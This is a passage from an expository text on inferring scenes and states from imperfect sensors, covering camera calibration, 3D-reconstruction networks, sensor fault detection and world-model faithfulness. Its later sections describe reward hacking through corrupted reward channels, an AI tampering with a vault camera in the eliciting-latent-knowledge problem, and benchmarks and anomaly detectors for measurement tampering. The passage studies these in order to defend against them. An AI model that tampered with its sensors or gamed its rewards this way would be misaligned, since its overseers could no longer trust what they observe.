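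The two scenes look the same in the first picture, because X/Z is the same in both. If the camera then moves 1 m to the right, a point on the right rail in the undistorted scene is straight ahead and appears at 0. In the distorted scene, the point at (0.5, 5) would appear at 1,000 × (0.5 − 1)/5 = −100. But if the principal point has also moved 100 pixels to the right between the pictures, this point also appears at 0. The same shift makes every other point match.

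A projective distortion keeps straight lines straight and keeps points on the same plane together on a plane, but it can change lengths and angles and make parallel lines no longer parallel. An *affine* distortion is milder and keeps parallel lines parallel. Linton and colleagues describe how, in the early 1990s, researchers argued that robots could often manage with models distorted in these ways, and developed methods for navigating and recognizing objects with affine models.

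### Self-calibration and the motions that defeat it

Converging rails fit the pictures only if the lens changes as the camera moves, so an engineer who knows that the lens stayed the same can reject that interpretation. *Self-calibration*, which Olivier Faugeras, Quang-Tuan Luong and Stephen Maybank introduced in 1992, uses this idea to recover the lens parameters from ordinary pictures, without a test pattern.

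A projective reconstruction leaves eight more numbers undetermined than a calibrated one. In the usual pinhole model, the lens has five parameters: horizontal and vertical focal lengths, two coordinates for the principal point, and a skew that is nearly always zero. If these are unknown but constant, each picture after the first supplies five constraints, so three pictures can be enough to determine those eight numbers. If everything is known except a focal length that changes with the zoom, each picture supplies four constraints, so two can be enough.

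The camera also has to turn. If it only slides, doubling the focal length and every distance along the camera's axis, including the camera's own movements, leaves all the pictures unchanged. A point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears at fX/Z in the image, where f is the focal length, and 2f × X/(2Z) = fX/Z. A cube could therefore produce the same pictures as a box twice as deep and twice as far away, seen through a lens with twice the focal length.

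Turning the camera can reveal its focal length. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 10° turn moves a point at the centre of the picture to 176 pixels from the centre, and moves a point already at 176 pixels to 364. If the focal length is 2,000 pixels, a turn of about 5° also moves the first point to 176, but moves the second only to about 355. The engineer doesn't need to know the angle, because the same turn moves both points and only one focal length fits both movements.

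In 1997, Peter Sturm catalogued the *critical motions*, the camera motions for which self-calibration fails. One of these is common in robotics, because a robot on a flat floor turns only about a vertical axis. If its camera is level, a room produces the same images as one twice as high seen through a lens with half the vertical focal length. Assuming square pixels, which most cameras have, rules out the taller room.

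Two pictures taken with different, unknown zooms don't determine the focal lengths if the camera points straight at the same object both times. Pictures from a camera that turns without moving can be used to recover the lens, but they contain no information about depth. Motions close to a critical one, where the pictures don't determine the answer, also cause trouble because small measurement errors can cause large errors in the result.

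### Bent lines

Real lenses also bend straight lines. A simple model moves each point towards or away from the centre of the picture:

r' = r(1 + k₁r²)

Here r is the distance from the centre divided by the focal length. With k₁ = −0.1, a point at r = 0.5 moves inwards by 0.0125, which is 12.5 pixels if f = 1,000. Bundle adjustment can treat k₁ as one more unknown. An engineer can also estimate it from a single picture of a building by finding the value that makes the walls straight.

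Lens distortion can be hard to distinguish from the shape of the scene. If a drone takes every picture looking straight down, a small error in k₁ has nearly the same effect as a slight curve in the ground, so a flat field can come out as a shallow dome. In 2014, Mike James and Stuart Robson found that adding some pictures taken at an angle greatly reduces this problem.

Fisheye lenses need a different formula. A pinhole camera would put an object 80° off its axis at 5.7 focal lengths from the centre of the picture, and it couldn't show an object at 90°. A common fisheye design makes the distance from the centre proportional to the angle, which puts the two objects at 1.4 and 1.6 focal lengths.

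In all these models, a few numbers describe the whole lens. This restriction matters as much as the assumption that the scene is still, because if a lens could bend each picture in its own arbitrary way, any scene could fit any set of pictures.

### Shape, paint and light

Lighting causes a further ambiguity when the viewpoint stays fixed. Sculptors use this ambiguity in bas-relief, where a shallow carving seen from the front can look much deeper than it is.

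Suppose a matte surface, seen from far away, rises towards the viewer with slope p from left to right. Its brightness is

β(ℓ_z − p ℓₓ)

where ℓₓ and ℓ_z are the sideways and frontal parts of the light, and β equals the paint's reflectance divided by √(1 + p²). A ridge with slopes of 1 and −1, lit from the left with ℓₓ = −0.5 and ℓ_z = 1, has brightnesses of 1.5β and 0.5β. If the ridge is half as deep, its slopes are 0.5 and −0.5. With ℓₓ = −1, the brightnesses are again 1.5β and 0.5β.

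To produce the same image, the shallow ridge needs light that is about 26% stronger and comes from 45° to the left instead of 27°, and paint on its slopes that reflects about 21% less. Peter Belhumeur, David Kriegman and Alan Yuille proved in the 1990s that changes in light and paint can compensate for the same kind of flattening on any matte surface under distant light, and that even the shadows fall in the same places. Changing the light doesn't help a viewer tell the shapes apart if the viewer doesn't know where it comes from.

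Knowing the light's direction would remove the ambiguity. So would knowing that the paint is uniform, because the shallow version needs darker paint on steep parts than on flat ones. The viewer could also look at the carving from the side.

### Networks that skip the adjustment

Since 2025, neural networks have been able to do much of this without step-by-step adjustment. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with about 1.2 billion parameters that takes one to hundreds of pictures. It outputs a depth for every pixel and nine numbers for each camera: four for orientation, three for position and two for field of view. Because the overall position, orientation and scale are undetermined, the first camera defines the coordinates, and the average distance of the scene's points from it is set to 1. The network therefore does not give distances in metres.

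The network was tested on ten pictures per scene from RealEstate10K, a dataset it had not trained on. The score combines errors in the cameras' relative orientation and direction of movement, and 100 is perfect. The network scored 85.3 in about 0.2 seconds, while the best earlier method scored 78.9 in about 10 seconds. Adding bundle adjustment raised the network's score to 93.5 and the total time to about 1.8 seconds, so explicit geometry was still useful.

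Predicting the camera separately also improved the reconstruction. In another test, the error in the scene's points was 0.834 without camera training and 0.709 with it. Calculating the points from the predicted depths and cameras, instead of predicting them directly, reduced the error further to 0.677.

VGGT can also reconstruct a scene from a single picture, or from pictures that don't overlap. Geometry alone doesn't determine depth in these cases, so the network has to rely on what scenes usually look like. Wang and colleagues show an oil painting for which VGGT recovers the depth of the painted scene, while an earlier network, DUSt3R, gives a slightly distorted plane. They count this as a success for VGGT, although the canvas itself is nearly flat.

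The successor, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was trained on over 15 times as much annotated data and on more varied scenes, including some with moving objects. On Sintel, a dataset made from an animated short film, its camera score with a strict 3° limit was 40.0, compared with 22.5 for the previous best. Moving objects make scale harder to determine, because an object that moves independently could be small and near or large and far, even if the scale of the background is known. The network can guess an object's scale from the usual size of similar objects. Its training still relies on older methods, since the pipeline that annotated the new videos includes COLMAP, a standard program that reconstructs scenes using bundle adjustment.

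*When Wider Views Fail* (2026) compared such networks on two scenes with central buildings, using views that spanned up to a full circle. In the first scene, VGGT's agreement with a reference reconstruction was 24% for the full circle, while VGGT-Ω's was 86%. In the second, the figures were 9% and 95%. Two scenes are a small sample, and the reference was an estimate, but these differences are large.

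### Unfamiliar lenses

Both versions of VGGT assume a pinhole camera with its principal point at the centre of the picture, so their nine numbers can't describe a fisheye lens. In *Fisheye3R*, Duan, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters and tried to fix it. They kept the network's existing weights fixed, added eight trainable vectors to most of its layers, and trained these vectors to recover the correct geometry from ordinary pictures warped with a fisheye formula. They also trained a version with fisheye recordings added to the data.

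Each cell below gives the typical error in the horizontal field of view, followed by a camera score for which 1 is perfect:

| Fisheye test set | Original VGGT | Trained on warped pictures | Fisheye recordings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNet++ | 13.0°, 0.38 | 4.4°, 0.66 | 4.6°, 0.68 |
| ADT | 7.4°, 0.46 | 1.4°, 0.75 | 1.7°, 0.78 |
| KITTI360 | 19.4°, 0.44 | 12.0°, 0.65 | 4.8°, 0.90 |

The large final improvement on KITTI360 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the added recordings included some from KITTI360 itself. The middle column is more informative because it shows that a small addition can adapt a network to a new kind of lens without changing what the network has learned about scenes. This is a practical benefit of separating the lens from the scene. The additions also worked with lens formulas that the training had not used. For another network, π³, they reduced the reconstruction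 error by about half or more on each of seven lens settings.

Cameras that see in every direction are harder still. In *Wid3R*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested networks on 360° pictures. VGGT scored 2.6 out of 100 for camera position and orientation, π³ scored 2.1, and their own network scored 79.9. For each pixel, their network predicts the viewing direction separately from the distance to the object seen there, so the directions describe the lens and the distances describe the scene. It represents the directions as a sum of a limited number of smooth patterns on a sphere, which can approximate many lenses.

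*PanoVGGT* (2026) attributes earlier networks' poor results on panoramas to the pinhole assumption in their design. Experiments by Jung and colleagues suggest that training data matters even more. Retraining π³ on their wide-angle data, without redesigning it, raised its score from 2.1 to 62.1. On one of the two fisheye datasets, the retrained π³ beat the new design by 72.6 to 68.2.

Wid3R also receives a label for the type of camera, so it doesn't have to infer everything from the pictures. On 360° pictures, the label reduced the average error of the predicted points only modestly, from 0.284 to 0.248. Like structure from motion, the method leaves the overall scale undetermined and doesn't model moving objects.

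### Choosing a sensor from a catalogue

The same approach can work when the type of sensor is unknown, provided there is a list of candidates. *Sensor Model Identification via Simultaneous Model Selection and State Variable Determination* (Brommer, Fornasier and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for robots that receive an unlabelled stream of measurements. Its seven candidate models cover position, rotation, velocity and magnetic field, some of them in two versions, but none is a camera model. The robot must already have a good estimate of its own position, orientation and motion.

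The method predicts the measurements with a weighted mix of seven models, and fits the weights together with unknowns such as where the sensor sits on the robot. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A further penalty pushes their standard deviation towards its maximum of 1/√7, or about 0.38, which occurs only when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Two weights of 0.5 give about 0.24.

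In 1,750 simulated trials, many with deliberately extreme noise, the method chose correctly 1,690 times. Brommer and colleagues then added a check that rejects doubtful choices, mainly when the two largest weights are close. It rejected 603 trials: all 60 errors and 543 correct choices. They set the thresholds using these same trials, so the check might miss some errors in new data.

They also tested the method on recordings from a real drone, where it correctly identified a magnetometer and a satellite-based velocity sensor. But identifying a sensor correctly did not guarantee the right parameters. When someone moved and turned the drone by hand, the method located the velocity sensor to within about 1 cm horizontally and 21 cm vertically. In a later part of the flight, when the signal was deteriorating and the drone turned little, one horizontal coordinate was wrong by more than 2 m. A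 velocity sensor mounted away from the drone's centre reads differently from one at the centre only while the drone is turning, so its position can't be determined from straight flight, much as a camera's focal length can't be determined by sliding the camera without turning it.

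## Using several sensors, and what happens when they fail together

The drone could identify an unlabelled sensor because it already had a good estimate of its own motion. A learner without such a trusted reference can sometimes check several untrusted sensors against one another.

Suppose a storeroom door is open half the time, and three sensors each report whether it is open. Nobody has checked their readings against the door itself. Let the state s be 1 when the door is open and −1 when it is shut, and code the readings x₁, x₂ and x₃ the same way. Each sensor is equally likely to be wrong whether the door is open or shut, and the sensors make mistakes independently of one another.

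If a sensor is right 90% of the time, its reading multiplied by the true state is 1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, which averages 0.8. In general, this average is r = 2 × accuracy − 1. The learner can't measure r directly because it never observes s, but it can measure how strongly two sensors agree. Since s² = 1 and the mistakes are independent,

E[x₁x₂] = E[x₁s] · E[x₂s] = r₁r₂

The correlation between two sensors is therefore the product of their r values. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give r values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The correlations are then 0.48 for sensors 1 and 2, 0.32 for sensors 1 and 3, and 0.24 for sensors 2 and 3. Multiplying the two correlations that involve sensor 1 and dividing by the third leaves r₁², so

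r₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

The same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the others. The learner now knows how accurate each sensor is without ever having seen the door, and can calculate how reliable each combination of readings is. All three sensors agree 51% of the time, and when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time. If sensor 1 reads "open" and the other two read "shut", the probability that the door is shut is about 51%, because the two weaker sensors together slightly outweigh the best one.

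Two sensors are not enough to determine each sensor's r value, because a correlation of 0.48 between them fits 0.8 and 0.6, but also 0.96 and 0.5, or a perfect sensor and one with 0.48. Even with three sensors, the learner can't tell r values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 from −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. With the negative values, the sensors are usually wrong and the door is shut whenever the original model has it open. Swapping the two states this way leaves all the readings the same. To exclude the swapped model, the learner only has to assume that one particular sensor is right more often than wrong.

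### The general result for three views

The calculation also works when the door isn't open half the time and the sensors' mistakes aren't symmetric. Suppose the environment has k possible states, all of which occur, and three sensors give readings that are independent once the state is fixed. Each sensor has a list of reading probabilities for each state. If, for every sensor, no state's list is a weighted sum of the other states' lists, then the joint distribution of the readings determines everything except the names of the states, including how often each state occurs and how each sensor responds to it. Joseph Kruskal proved the underlying algebraic theorem in 1977, and Elizabeth Allman, Catherine Matias and John Rhodes applied it to hidden-variable models in 2009.

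The three views can be of different kinds, such as a camera, a microphone and a scale, but each must respond to the states in enough different ways. If the door can be open, shut or ajar, three on-off sensors are no longer enough, but five normally are, because the learner can treat a pair of on-off sensors as one sensor with four possible readings.

### When two sensors share a wire

All of this assumes that the sensors make mistakes independently. Suppose that three sensors are each right 80% of the time, so r is 0.6 for each, but sensors 1 and 2 share a wire and always give the same reading. Their correlation is 1, and each has a correlation of 0.36 with sensor 3. The formula then gives r values of 1, 1 and 0.36, so the learner estimates that sensors 1 and 2 are perfect and that sensor 3 is right only 68% of the time. It has inferred the signal on the wire instead of the state of the door.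 It will then ignore sensor 3, the only sensor that could reveal a fault in the wire.

A fourth sensor makes it possible to detect this. Four sensors have six correlations but only four r values, and independence requires

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃

where c₁₂ is the correlation between sensors 1 and 2. If sensor 4 is independent and also right 80% of the time, the first product is 0.36 and the other two are about 0.13, so the learner can tell that something is wrong. But if all four sensors get their signal from a single relay that is itself sometimes wrong, and add independent mistakes of their own, the three products are equal. The learner then recovers the state of the relay, and no calculation with these readings can tell it that the relay and the door sometimes differ.

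Adding sensors doesn't help with a fault that affects all of them. Three independent sensors that are each right 80% of the time are all wrong in 0.8% of cases, and ten are all wrong about once in 10 million. But if a common fault makes every sensor give the wrong reading 2% of the time, they will all be wrong in at least 2% of cases however many there are, and each of these cases looks to the learner like a change in the world.

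### Following the consequences

If the learner knows how the parts of the world affect one another, it can check a strange reading by looking for the effects a real change would have. In a boiler, the burner heats the water, and the water's temperature determines the steam pressure. If the thermometer suddenly reads low but the pressure is normal for that burner setting, the thermometer is probably faulty. If the pressure is low too, the water has probably cooled.

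*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing measurement errors from changes in the process being measured. Every variable has a true value and a reading. A measurement error changes only the reading, while a change in the process alters the true value and whatever depends on it. The algorithm needs a map of which variables affect which, and it favors explanations with few separate failures.

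One test of the method used 5,000 New York taxi trips. One trip had a recorded distance of 9.4 miles, although it lasted 12 seconds, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. The algorithm correctly treated the distance as a measurement error. It classified a $52 fare for a 1.8-mile trip as a change in the process, which was also correct because the trip came under a flat fare for Kennedy airport. In tests on a physical rig with medium-strength disturbances, the method located 90% of the causes when it had the correct map. On a biological dataset with weaker disturbances, it and all the competing methods did poorly.

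The method can't classify every anomaly. In the boiler example, the steam pressure affects nothing but the gauge, so even infinite data would not show whether an odd pressure reading came from the gauge or the steam. The method also assumes that readings don't influence the process. A thermostat breaks this assumption because a falsely low temperature reading makes it turn up the burner.

More seriously, the method treats failures as independent. If someone rigs both the thermometer and the pressure gauge to read low, cooler water explains both readings with one change instead of two. The preference for few failures, which makes the method work on ordinary faults, then favours the wrong explanation.

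### Ignoring readings that surprise the model

A world model can also compare its sensor readings with its own predictions. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) does this with DreamerV3, a reconstruction model that predicts its next internal state from its history, then revises the prediction using the new readings. *Surprise* measures how much the revised estimate differs from the prediction. If both are bell curves with variance 1, the surprise is half the squared distance between their centres. A distance of 0.2 gives a surprise of 0.02, and a distance of 3 gives 4.5.

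When a reading is unusually surprising, the method looks for the subset of sensors with the lowest surprise and ignores the rest. The researchers randomly masked sensors during training so that a missing sensor would not itself be surprising. In the driving simulator CARLA, they added glare, delays, blocked views and other faults to up to five sensors. The agent identified the failed sensors and still earned high rewards. In Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, it was also more robust than agents without this selection step. At least one sensor always worked in these experiments.

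For an agent with one sensor, the method first tries to remove the noise from a bad picture. If the result is too far from what the model can reconstruct, the agent discards it and relies on its prediction, which can slowly drift away from reality. The researchers applied the same idea to Cosmos, a video generator, with noisy input videos. Its average quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810, but the score measures qualities such as smoothness and consistency, and a smooth video can still show the wrong events.

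Low surprise is an imperfect sign that a sensor works. If a child runs into the road and only the camera shows it, the agent can minimize its surprise by ignoring the camera. A fake picture of an empty road would cause no surprise if the model had predicted an empty road.

Sensor readings can also be accurate but irrelevant, such as images of a television flickering behind a robot. In 2022, Tongzhou Wang and colleagues introduced Denoised MDPs for this problem. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards.) The method sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it is relevant to the reward, and keeps only what meets both conditions. Applying the control criterion too literally is risky, since a driver can't control a traffic light but needs to see it. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*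 (2024), Denoised MDPs separated relevant from irrelevant parts of a scene, but their performance among visual distractions was moderate and varied a lot. In a comparison by Zollicoffer and colleagues on a four-lane driving task, their single-sensor method scored higher than the 2024 paper's own model with every type of noise.

Denoised MDPs use the reward to determine which information is relevant, but an agent usually learns its reward through a sensor too. If that sensor is faulty, the agent may keep the wrong information.

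### Rewards from a faulty sensor

People who train an AI system usually care about the state of the world, but they have to train it on sensor readings. A cleaning robot that gets its reward from a dirt sensor can get as much reward by covering the sensor as by cleaning the floor. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example from a boat-racing game, where an agent got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. It also describes a hypothetical house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

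Let Ṙ(s) be the true reward in state s, between 0 and 1. The agent observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

where the function Cₛ describes how that state distorts the reward. In the shower, it turns every true reward into 1.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any reward and any distortion are possible, no agent can reliably do well. Every world has a mirror world where the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) instead of Ṙ(s) and the distortions exactly compensate, so the agent observes the same things in both. An agent that earns 80 units of true reward in 100 steps in one world earns 20 in the other. The mirror world is much like the door model in which all three sensors are usually wrong. An agent's *regret* is the true reward it loses compared with the best possible behaviour, and every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

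They then limited the problem to a few corrupt states in an environment where good states are common and easy to reach. Even there, they constructed cases in which an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one settles in the worst state. With ten states that could be corrupt, it loses 0.9 units per step out of a possible 1. The agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence from elsewhere that a corrupt state's high reward is false.

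The remedy is feedback from outside the affected state, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose the robot can observe the rewards of both the kitchen and the shower from either room, and at most one room distorts what it observes. In both rooms, it observes a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. If either value were false, both rooms would have to be distorting it, so both values must be correct. If the robot could observe only the reward of the room it was in, it would get the same two values but couldn't tell whether one of them was false.

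In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing that reward from a place that the designers have made safe. It can also take a majority vote among observations from more than 2q places, if at most q of them are corrupt. With two corrupt places, five are enough, because at least three will give the correct answer. The average loss per step then falls to zero over time. Such feedback could come from a supervisor's occasional careful evaluations, an expert's behaviour or even stories about which outcomes people value.

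Unlike the door calculation, this vote works even if the corrupt places all give the same false answer. It instead needs a limit on how many places are corrupt. That limit is hard to guarantee if the agent can spread the corruption, for example by tampering with the line to its supervisor. If every place distorts the rewards in a consistent way, voting won't reveal the distortion. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the assumption suits sensor errors better than a supervisor with biased judgment.

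Their other proposal is to make the agent choose less precisely. If 100 states appear to have high rewards and five of them are corrupt, an agent that picks one of the 100 at random will usually avoid the corrupt ones, while an agent that seeks the highest reading may always end up in one.

### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

An AI system that makes complicated plans might corrupt all its sensors at once, and people might be unable to tell from the plan. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a diamond kept in a vault and watched by a camera. A predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. A search procedure then chooses actions whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera,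 and people can't tell the difference from the video.

Christiano and colleagues think it's sensible to install many independent sensors, including cameras that watch one another, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor. They also consider it dangerous if people have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

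They suggest using the predictor's internal state. If the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond *because* a robber will tamper with the camera, that state must somehow reflect the tampering. One could train a second network, the *reporter*, to answer questions from this state, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The training examples would be simple situations in which people are sure of the answer.

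But at least two reporters would give perfect answers in training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at every position in space, this reporter finds the diamond and checks whether its position is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude after seeing the video and the actions. In simple situations people conclude correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when the video would fool people. If people make occasional mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator has an advantage in training because it reproduces them.

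The spring cart recordings left a similar ambiguity, which a few trials without a push would have settled. People can't run an equivalent trial here, because they don't know the right answer in the situations that matter. Preferring the simpler reporter may not resolve the ambiguity either, since simplicity is as limited a guide here as it was for separating environments from sensors.

This argument is about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find, and they look for a method that would work even if the predictor were inconveniently organized. An engineer who only needs a method that usually works might accept a weaker guarantee. Friedl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they argue for an impossibility that holds even with perfect feedback during training.

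### Testing tampering detectors

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault problem into experiments with language models. Each example has a hidden fact and several yes-or-no measurements of it. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements always match the fact. In the *untrusted* ones, all the measurements are sometimes positive even though the fact is false, which the researchers call a fake positive. The learner gets all the measurements but not the hidden facts of the untrusted examples, and must score real positives higher than fake ones.

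Each example in the vault dataset is a short Python program. A list starts with a diamond in it, a "protector" and a "robber" take actions, and three lines of code then check the list for a diamond's shine, its hardness and the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has already rewritten the functions that report the shine and print the contents. The training set has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

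One method uses redundancy among sensors. When tampering corrupts some sensors' readings but not others, the measurements disagree. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe on the model's internal state to recognize these disagreements. They applied the probe to examples in which all the measurements were positive, hoping that successful tampering would resemble failed tampering inside the model.

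| Dataset | Hidden fact | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the list? | Three checks of the list | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Does the AI in a story reach its profit target? | What three audits would find, according to GPT-4 | The disagreement probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | The disagreement probe clearly beat the baselines |
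| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Its test results | The simple baselines did best |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the vault results, reporting in one place that none of the four methods came close to a classifier trained on the true answers and in another that all four did. The vault programs are also the least realistic of the four datasets. The results were worst for function correctness, the dataset closest to a problem developers already face.

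The disagreement probe needs failed tampering attempts to learn from. The text and function datasets contain none that leave strong evidence of tampering, which may be one reason the results on them are weaker. A capable system that tampered only when it could fool every sensor would not provide such examples either. The researchers also wrote or generated the tampering themselves, so none of the examples came from an AI system that had learned to tamper during training.

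### Looking for a different explanation

People might be able to detect tampering without knowing what it looks like. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using examples without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond, then checking whether the same reason applies to a new plan. Normally the video shows a diamond because there is one in front of the camera. If a new plan leads to the same video for another reason, people can reject the plan without understanding what it does. They might also reject some good plans, because a harmless new way of protecting the diamond could change the reason too.

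*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tries a statistical version of this idea. Its hypothesis is that anomalous examples produce outliers in the network's internal activity. The test models had learned to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. Detectors separated the two kinds of question very well on some tasks.

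But this success depended on the model. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that on tasks other than arithmetic, detection was much worse with Llama 3.1 8B than with Mistral 7B, although both had the same training and Llama still showed the Bob behaviour. In Llama, the average internal states for Alice and Bob questions were closer together. A model can therefore switch to giving wrong answers without an easily visible change in its overall activity. EleutherAI calls the results discouraging.

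In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept that feedback will be imperfect, so they label each training example with a description of its evaluator. After training, they ask the model for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator. In one experiment, they trained a language model on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant. When they used the label "unbiased" after training, 64.8% of the model's answers were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model, before this training, gave even-handed answers 82.0% of the time.

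In the other experiment, a model had to check users' answers to one-digit additions. It received a reward of 1 for correctly pointing out a mistake and between 0.5 and 1.5 for wrongly agreeing with the user, and a label showed how much the evaluator favoured agreement. The researchers then gave the model a label they had left out of training, for an evaluator who gives no reward for wrong agreement. The model wrongly accepted 21.6% of the incorrect answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The results varied widely, and the model learned to follow the label in six of nine training runs.

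This problem is much easier than the vault problem. Whenever the reward for wrong agreement was below 1, the model earned more by answering truthfully, so its training included evaluators who favoured correct answers. In the vault problem, nobody can provide such examples for tampering that people cannot detect.

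## How far current AI systems make the separation

In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether three latent world models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, are faithful, meaning that different states get different encodings and that actions change the encodings as they change the world. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing pictures and predicting rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards and future encodings without reconstruction. LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues, uses neither reconstruction nor rewards.

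The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, swing up a pole by moving the cart it stands on, and reach a target with Reacher, a two-joint arm. For each task, the researchers trained four copies of each model on pictures and four on the true state.

### Good control with poor predictions

Their main measure is *latent rollout consistency*, or LRC. The model encodes the start of a recording, then receives only the recorded actions and predicts its own encoding H steps later. LRC compares this prediction, ẑ_H, with the encoding the model computes when it sees the real readings up to that step:

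LRC(H) = R²(h(x₀, …, x_H), ẑ_H)

A perfect model scores 100% at every H. An encoder could score well by leaving out whatever is hard to predict, so the researchers also trained nonlinear probes to recover each position and velocity.

Probes can also mislead, because they don't measure how well a model predicts. In a demonstration without any learned model, a planner controlled the cart using the true simulator, with noise added to the simulator's predictions. Because the planner worked directly with the true state, probes scored a perfect 1 throughout, while the reward and LRC both fell. Maes and colleagues had used probes to argue that LeWorldModel's encodings capture physical structure. That may be true, but it is little evidence of how well the model predicts.

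On the cart and pole, high reward and high LRC did not always occur together. A version of TD-MPC2 that received one picture and the true velocities earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 it earned with the true state, although its LRC after 30 steps was only 5%. LeWorldModel had an LRC of 96.7% after ten steps when it learned from pictures, but its planner earned only 151, compared with 757 from the true state.

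TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 receive a new image at every step, so they don't have to rely on long predictions. Their learned controllers may also store knowledge about the effects of actions that the explicit prediction rule lacks. LeWorldModel's planner relies only on predictions. Thirty steps cover less than a second of simulated time, and swinging up the pole takes longer than that.

The choice of test recordings may explain part of the gap. The recordings came from random actions that covered many states. Half of LeWorldModel's training data came from the same random policy, whereas TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 trained on data their own controllers generated. The recordings may therefore have included situations less familiar to those two models, where the theorem on action variation allows large errors.

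### Missing velocity and a scrambled state

Models trained on the true state predicted much better than models trained on pictures. One possible reason is that a single picture doesn't show velocity. To test this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave some picture-based models the true velocities of the cart and pole. The table shows LRC after ten steps, followed by the probe's error for velocity. An error of 100% equals the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

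| Input | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 97.4%, 1.2% | 100.0%, 0.7% |
| Three pictures | 29.6%, 11.5% | 96.7%, 10.2% |
| Three pictures and true velocities | 80.8%, 1.9% | 99.6%, 1.3% |
| One picture | 27.7%, 130.6% | 79.4%, 130.4% |
| One picture and true velocities | 79.5%, 1.8% | 99.3%, 1.3% |

With one picture, the velocity error fell from about 130% to between 1% and 2%. The researchers had supplied the velocities, so this mainly confirms that the encoding contained them. The improvement in LRC is more informative, because the models received velocity only at the start of each prediction and had to carry it forward from there. The table also shows that LeWorldModel scored 79.4% on LRC with an encoding that contained no usable velocity, so LRC should be read alongside a probe.

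DreamerV3 got worse, with its LRC falling from 63.8% to 37.9%, possibly because its design lets it use the velocities to interpret a picture but not to predict the next state. Better velocities also did little to improve control. LeWorldModel's reward with three pictures rose only from 151 to 178.

The other experiment removed the camera. A fixed network with up to three layers scrambled the five numbers that describe the cart and pole, and the model received the five scrambled numbers. Each layer mixes the numbers linearly, and between layers negative numbers shrink to a fifth of their size, so −5 becomes −1 but 5 stays 5. Both steps are invertible, so the scrambling loses no information at any depth.

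LeWorldModel's controller solved the task with the raw state and with a one-layer scrambler, but failed with two or three layers. A single layer only mixes the state linearly, so the controller failed whenever the distortion was nonlinear. The probe's error for position was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two. Both errors are small, so it is surprising that the controller succeeded in one case and failed in the other. Every copy of the model used the same scrambler at a given depth, and a different one might have been easier.

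Klindt and colleagues recovered scrambled states almost perfectly, but they had two advantages that this test lacks. Their states were Gaussian, and their encoder mirrored the scrambler.

These experiments bear on two of three questions that people often confuse: what the reading contains and whether training finds a faithful model. The one-picture result concerns the first. Three pictures are enough to estimate velocity, so the remaining error of 10% to 11% reflects how well training uses them. The scrambled state contains everything, and each relabelling gives a faithful model of it, but training found none. Neither experiment tests the third question, whether the data single out one model, because a perfect model scores 100% under any relabelling. The gap between reward and LRC doesn't answer any of the three questions by itself, since a low LRC can come from the encoder, the prediction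 rule or both.

All three tasks are deterministic and have at most two motor commands. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that every latent world model fails this way. Still, training methods that don't find a faithful model of a pole on a cart seem unlikely to find one of a more complex environment, such as a kitchen.

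### Moving the camera

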